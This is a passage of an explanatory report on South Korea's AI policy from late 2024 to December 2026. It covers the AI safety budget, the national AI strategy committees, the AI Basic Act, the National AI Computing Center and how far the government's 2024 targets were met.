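The ministry proposed 27.4 billion won for AI safety and trust in 2027, against more than 6 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure, according to Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). Another Democratic member, Lee Ju-hee, obtained the figures and accused the government of pressing only the accelerator. In *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, 박 (2026) calculated the ratio as 224 to one. This ratio exaggerates the neglect, because data centres and chips cost far more than testing. Still, the whole safety allocation, of which the institute is only one possible recipient, is less than a quarter of what the British institute alone spends in a year. After parliament's plenary session on 2 December, 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, put total government spending on AI for 2027 at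 9.4 trillion won.

The ministry responded by promising a national AI safety plan by December 2026. It set up a working group of about 25 people, which began work in October. *정부, AI 안전 종합계획 마련…12월 수립 목표* (김, 2026) describes three draft strategies: a national system for managing AI safety, greater capacity to deal with the most advanced AI, and protection in everyday life. Lee Jin-su, the ministry official in charge of AI policy, said that Korea had laid the groundwork for balancing innovation and safety but now needed a stronger national response to the risks of advanced AI.

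Korea AISI belongs to the group, alongside other public agencies, Korean and foreign companies, trade associations and experts. The published list of participants includes no civil society groups, which had complained of being excluded before the Seoul summit. The National AI Strategy Committee, which replaced the National AI Committee in 2025, also takes part, but the ministry is writing the plan.

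## What became of the committee and its other promises, October 2024 to December 2026

The National AI Committee held its first workshop on 2 December 2024 and promised to produce the full national strategy by the end of March 2025, The Korea Times reported in *Presidential AI committee to devise nat'l AI strategy early next year* (2024). The next night Yoon declared martial law. Parliament voted it down within hours and impeached him on 14 December, which left the committee without its chair less than three months after its launch. The committee continued its work, and the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025.

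### The third meeting and DeepSeek

The committee held its third meeting on 20 February 2025, when Choi Sang-mok, the finance minister, was acting president. About 40 people attended, according to Venture Square's *National Artificial Intelligence Commission, 3rd National Artificial Intelligence Commission held*. Neither that account nor the science ministry's paper for the meeting gives the date or business of the second meeting.

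The meeting was largely a response to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that in January had released a model rivalling those of the big American firms. DeepSeek said it had needed only 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips, and one Korean technology chief told officials that this gave hope to a country short of hardware. The Ministry of Science and ICT was less optimistic in its paper for the meeting. In 2023 the whole of South Korea had 1,961 H100s, the stronger chip on which Nvidia based the H800, so DeepSeek's reported total was about equal to the national stock. The ministry put Korea 1.3 years behind the United States in AI technology, and China 0.9 years behind.

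Choi said Korea had to build a globally competitive model, as Jie (2025), in *Acting president outlines plan to develop 'Korean ChatGPT'*, reported. The committee approved measures in three areas:

- **Computing.** The government would obtain 10,000 advanced graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, during 2025. A new supercomputer would add 8,000 in the first half of 2026.
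- **Models.** A few teams, chosen by competition, would get data and GPUs to build a large language model of the highest international standard. A separate research programme on artificial general intelligence, costing almost 1 trillion won, would run from 2026 to 2032.
- **Talent.** Early-career researchers could lead projects worth about 2 billion won a year. The government also planned joint graduate schools with companies and a televised AI contest modelled on the cooking show *Culinary Class Wars*.

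The talent measures seemed likely to struggle, judging by the ministry's own figures. An AI researcher with a doctorate could start on 1.26 billion won a year at one foreign company, compared with 414 million at a Korean one.

Safety had been one of four flagship projects in September. In the February paper, Korea AISI appears in a single line under "disaster and safety", after AI for security cameras and for accident prevention in factories. The ministry set aside 3.6 billion won for the institute's cooperation with other countries in 2025, less than the 4.7 billion for the cameras. It also planned to start work that year on mutual recognition of safety tests with the United States, Britain and others. The institute's director was still asking for mutual recognition in November 2026.

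The strategy due by March seems never to have appeared, possibly because of Yoon's fall from power. On 15 April, eleven days after the court removed him, the ministries issued a joint follow-up paper that covered only the February measures, and the next government wrote its own plan. DeepSeek had given the ministries a new reason to spend, and they linked the measures to a proposed supplementary budget of about 1.8 trillion won for AI, including 1.46 trillion for the 10,000 GPUs, their servers and the software to run them.

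### Lee Jae-myung's committee

Lee Jae-myung won the presidential election of June 2025 after promising to strengthen the committee and lead AI policy himself. His government issued a new decree on 4 September, and the National AI Strategy Committee held its first meeting four days later. This table draws on a comparison of the two bodies by the law firm Shin & Kim, and its last row adds the change of January 2026.

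| | National AI Committee | National AI Strategy Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | The president | The president |
| Maximum membership | 45 | 50 |
| Vice-chairs | One | Three, one of them full-time |
| Ministers added | | Defence, health, environment, labour, small business |
| Powers added | | Long-term national strategy, coordination between ministries, checks on results |
| Council of chief AI officers | None | Vice-ministers and deputy heads of local governments |
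| Legal basis | Presidential decree | Presidential decree, then the AI Basic Act from January 2026 |

The power to check results is probably the most important change. Ha Jung-woo, who now runs the committee, had earlier chaired a subcommittee of the presidential committee on digital government. Money Today's *Ha Jeong-woo* (2026) reports that he said the new body, unlike that one, could evaluate ministries and review their budget plans. DigitalToday reported that the committee also published a single account of the government's AI spending in March 2026, which put the total at 9.9 trillion won for 741 projects in 41 ministries and agencies.

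The main product of Lee's committee is the Korea AI Action Plan, which it approved on 25 February 2026 after collecting 559 public comments. The plan covers 2026 to 2028 and contains 99 tasks, broken down into 326 recommendations, each with a responsible ministry and a deadline. Of these recommendations, 266 were due in 2026. The committee could check them one by one, whereas the "policy direction" that Yoon's ministry had published set large national targets.

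The new government kept much of the earlier agenda, however. The plan's stated vision is still to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, as Lee reported in *South Korea finalises AI action plan to advance into global top three*. Computing, Korean models, Korean chips and the spread of AI through industry and government remain central. The plan also adds new ranking targets, including first place in "physical AI", such as robots, by 2030.

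Safety was among the flagship projects of 2024, but none of the plan's twelve strategic areas has it in its title. Some safety work comes under infrastructure, where the National Intelligence Service is to prepare, with other ministries, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI could make worse. By mid-2027 it is also to build a site where private experts can try to break into public-sector AI systems. Under the next-generation technology area, the Ministry of Science and ICT is to found a national superintelligence institute by the end of 2026 to develop artificial general intelligence. The committee justifies the institute as a way into the top three.

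In its first review of the plan, the committee found 288 of the 326 recommendations on schedule, according to Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Baek Kyun to Also Serve as AI Strategy Committee* (2026). This is weak evidence of success because the ministries assessed themselves before the subcommittees reviewed them, and only 81 recommendations had been due by the end of March. "On schedule" therefore mostly meant that a ministry had started work on a recommendation.

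The committee also changed its leader twice in 2026. Lim Moon-young, the first full-time vice-chair, left in May to run for parliament. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, filled in until Ha took over on 31 August. Ha had been Lee's senior secretary for AI before he ran for parliament and lost.

By November 2026 the full committee had met only three times in fourteen months, as ZDNet Korea noted, and the subcommittees handled most of the work. Ha, not the president, chaired the third meeting on 6 November, where the committee set up seven task forces (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). One has until June 2027 to find ten additions to the Action Plan that would prepare Korea for superintelligence. Another has until March to draw up at least three scenarios for breakdown and recovery at AI data centres. Others will test Korean models on Korean chips and look for a trillion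 tokens (words or parts of words) of training data. The task forces were due to start work at the end of November.

### The AI Basic Act

Parliament passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, five days before the government's deadline. Twelve days earlier, it had impeached the president who set that deadline. The Act merged 19 bills, according to the OECD, and needed opposition votes to pass. It took effect in January 2026.

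The Act puts the strictest duties on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. Its main requirements are these:

- Companies must tell users in advance that a product relies on high-impact or generative AI. They must also label what generative AI produces, with a clear notice on realistic fakes.
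- Providers of high-impact AI must manage its risks, explain its results as far as is technically possible, protect users, keep records and have people supervise it.
- Developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and monitor it for accidents. The government set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

The Act also gave the committee a statutory basis. It allows the science minister to run a safety institute but does not require the minister to do so.

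Civil society groups opposed the bill in late 2024. They objected that, unlike the European Union's AI Act, it banned no use of AI, and that it exempted defence and national security. They also wanted rights for people who are subject to an AI system but don't use it themselves, such as job applicants rejected by an employer's software. The Ministry of Science and ICT had already answered such criticism in May by warning against overregulation.

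The groups got little of what they wanted. The final law does include fines, which the bill had lacked in May, but the maximum is 30 million won (about $20,000), a trivial sum for a large developer. At the new committee's launch, the government announced a grace period without fines, as Asia Business Daily's *Presidential National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee Launched* reported, and later said the period would last at least a year. Companies therefore had legal duties throughout 2026 but faced no fines for neglecting them.

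The committee returned to AI legislation in November 2026 because members of parliament had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous parliament's four years. It told ministries to amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before writing new ones, and to clarify existing rules for companies rather than add duties. Ministries should still legislate quickly if misuse of AI threatens people's lives, safety or basic rights and existing law cannot deal with it.

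The main exception is defence and national security, which the Act does not cover. The committee wants a separate law for them, which would fill a gap the civil society groups had pointed out, but perhaps not as they hoped. In defence, the Action Plan is meant to remove delays in adopting AI, so the new law may do more to speed up military AI than to restrain it.

### The National AI Computing Center

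In February 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT expected to choose a partner for the centre and start building before the end of the year. Two tenders failed. The terms probably put companies off, since the government changed them in September. It raised the limit on private ownership from 49 percent to more than 70 percent and dropped the requirement that half the chips be Korean.

The government had begun to retreat on Korean chips earlier. In February the ministry wanted them to make up 50 percent of the centre's chips by 2030. In April the ministries wrote "up to 50 percent", and by September there was no requirement. Losing it mattered because the centre was partly meant to create demand for Korean chips, although Bae still promised to support them.

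The third tender closed on 21 October 2025 with one bidder, a consortium led by Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT company. It proposed a site in Haenam, on the south-western coast, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium to Build "National AI Computing Center" in Haenam*. The ministry confirmed the consortium's selection on 11 May 2026. Its members include Naver Cloud, Kakao, KT and Samsung Electronics, and the cost is 2.5 trillion won for 15,000 AI chips, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium Finalized as Operator for National AI Computing Center Project*. In 2024 the government had announced a maximum of 2 trillion won, a figure that still appears in the headline of Han (2026), *South Korea Joins the Global GPU War*.

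Construction began on 3 August 2026 and should finish by 2028. MLex's *Construction begins on South Korea's national AI computing center* (2026) reported that the centre will offer some services in 2027, but on computers Samsung SDS already owns. The government can therefore say it kept to the 2027 opening date it gave in April 2025, though the new building will add little by then. The number and type of chips may change with the market, according to Money Today's *B200 and 15,000 GPUs also flexible* (2026).

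### The other targets

| Promise of September 2024 | Position by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety institute in November 2024 | Opened on 27 November 2024 | Met |
| AI Basic Act by the end of 2024 | Passed on 26 December 2024 | Met |
| Full national strategy (dated in December 2024 to early 2025) | Apparently never published; a new government's plan followed in February 2026 | Missed |
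| Computing center for up to 2 trillion won | 2.5 trillion won, under construction, due by 2028 | Changed |
| Computing power of more than two exaflops | Replaced by 50,000 government GPUs by the end of 2028 | Changed |
| 65 trillion won of private investment, 2024 to 2027 | No running total in the committee's anniversary report | Not yet due |
| Ten AI unicorns by 2030 | None in 2024; interim goal of five by 2027 | Not yet due |
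| 200,000 people with AI skills by 2030 | About 51,000 in 2023 | Not yet due |
| AI in use in 70% of industry and 95% of the public sector by 2030 | Never clearly defined | Not yet due |
| Economic effect of 310 trillion won by 2026 | No official statistic isolates it | Untraceable |
| Top three in the world by 2027 | Goal kept, with 2030 as a new date for AI technology | Changed |

Korea has made the most progress on computing power. The government had distributed 13,000 GPUs to researchers, companies and national projects by spring 2026, according to Asia Business Daily, although the newspaper's breakdown adds up to only 10,000. Money Today reported in September that the government had also secured more than 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which are two generations newer than the H100. They could probably do more AI work than the 30,000 H100s that the president's office had used to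 explain the original target. That target looks within reach, although the secured chips may not be running yet. Ha called the supply of GPUs the committee's most effective achievement in its first year.

The 65 trillion won that companies promised to invest is harder to track without a breakdown of the original sum. The government delivered part of what it had offered them in return. In February 2025 it moved to classify AI as a national strategic technology, which allows tax credits of 30 to 50 percent on research and 15 to 35 percent on investment. A law to support AI data centres followed in 2026. Companies would have built some of those centres without the incentives, so even a final total above 65 trillion won would not show how much investment the incentives caused.

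Lee's committee is already aiming beyond the unicorn target, with a planned scheme to develop AI start-ups worth more than $10 billion, ten times the value of a unicorn, by 2030. At its first anniversary, the committee reported that the number of test cities for self-driving cars had risen from one to six. It also reported on document formats that AI can read. Money Today's account of that report includes no count of unicorns or of people with AI skills.

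Ha restated the top-three goal on the day he took office (안, 2026, *하정우 국가AI전략위 부위원장 "AI 3대 강국 위해 국가 역량 총결집*). The government has still not settled on an index to measure this by. For the February 2025 meeting, the science ministry combined rankings from Stanford, Oxford, Tortoise Media and the Boston Consulting Group, and grouped Korea with Singapore, Britain and France as competitors for third place. The target date has also become less firm. The Action Plan gives 2030 as the date for joining the top three in AI technology, while Ha describes the years to 2030 as the "golden window" for spreading AI through the country.
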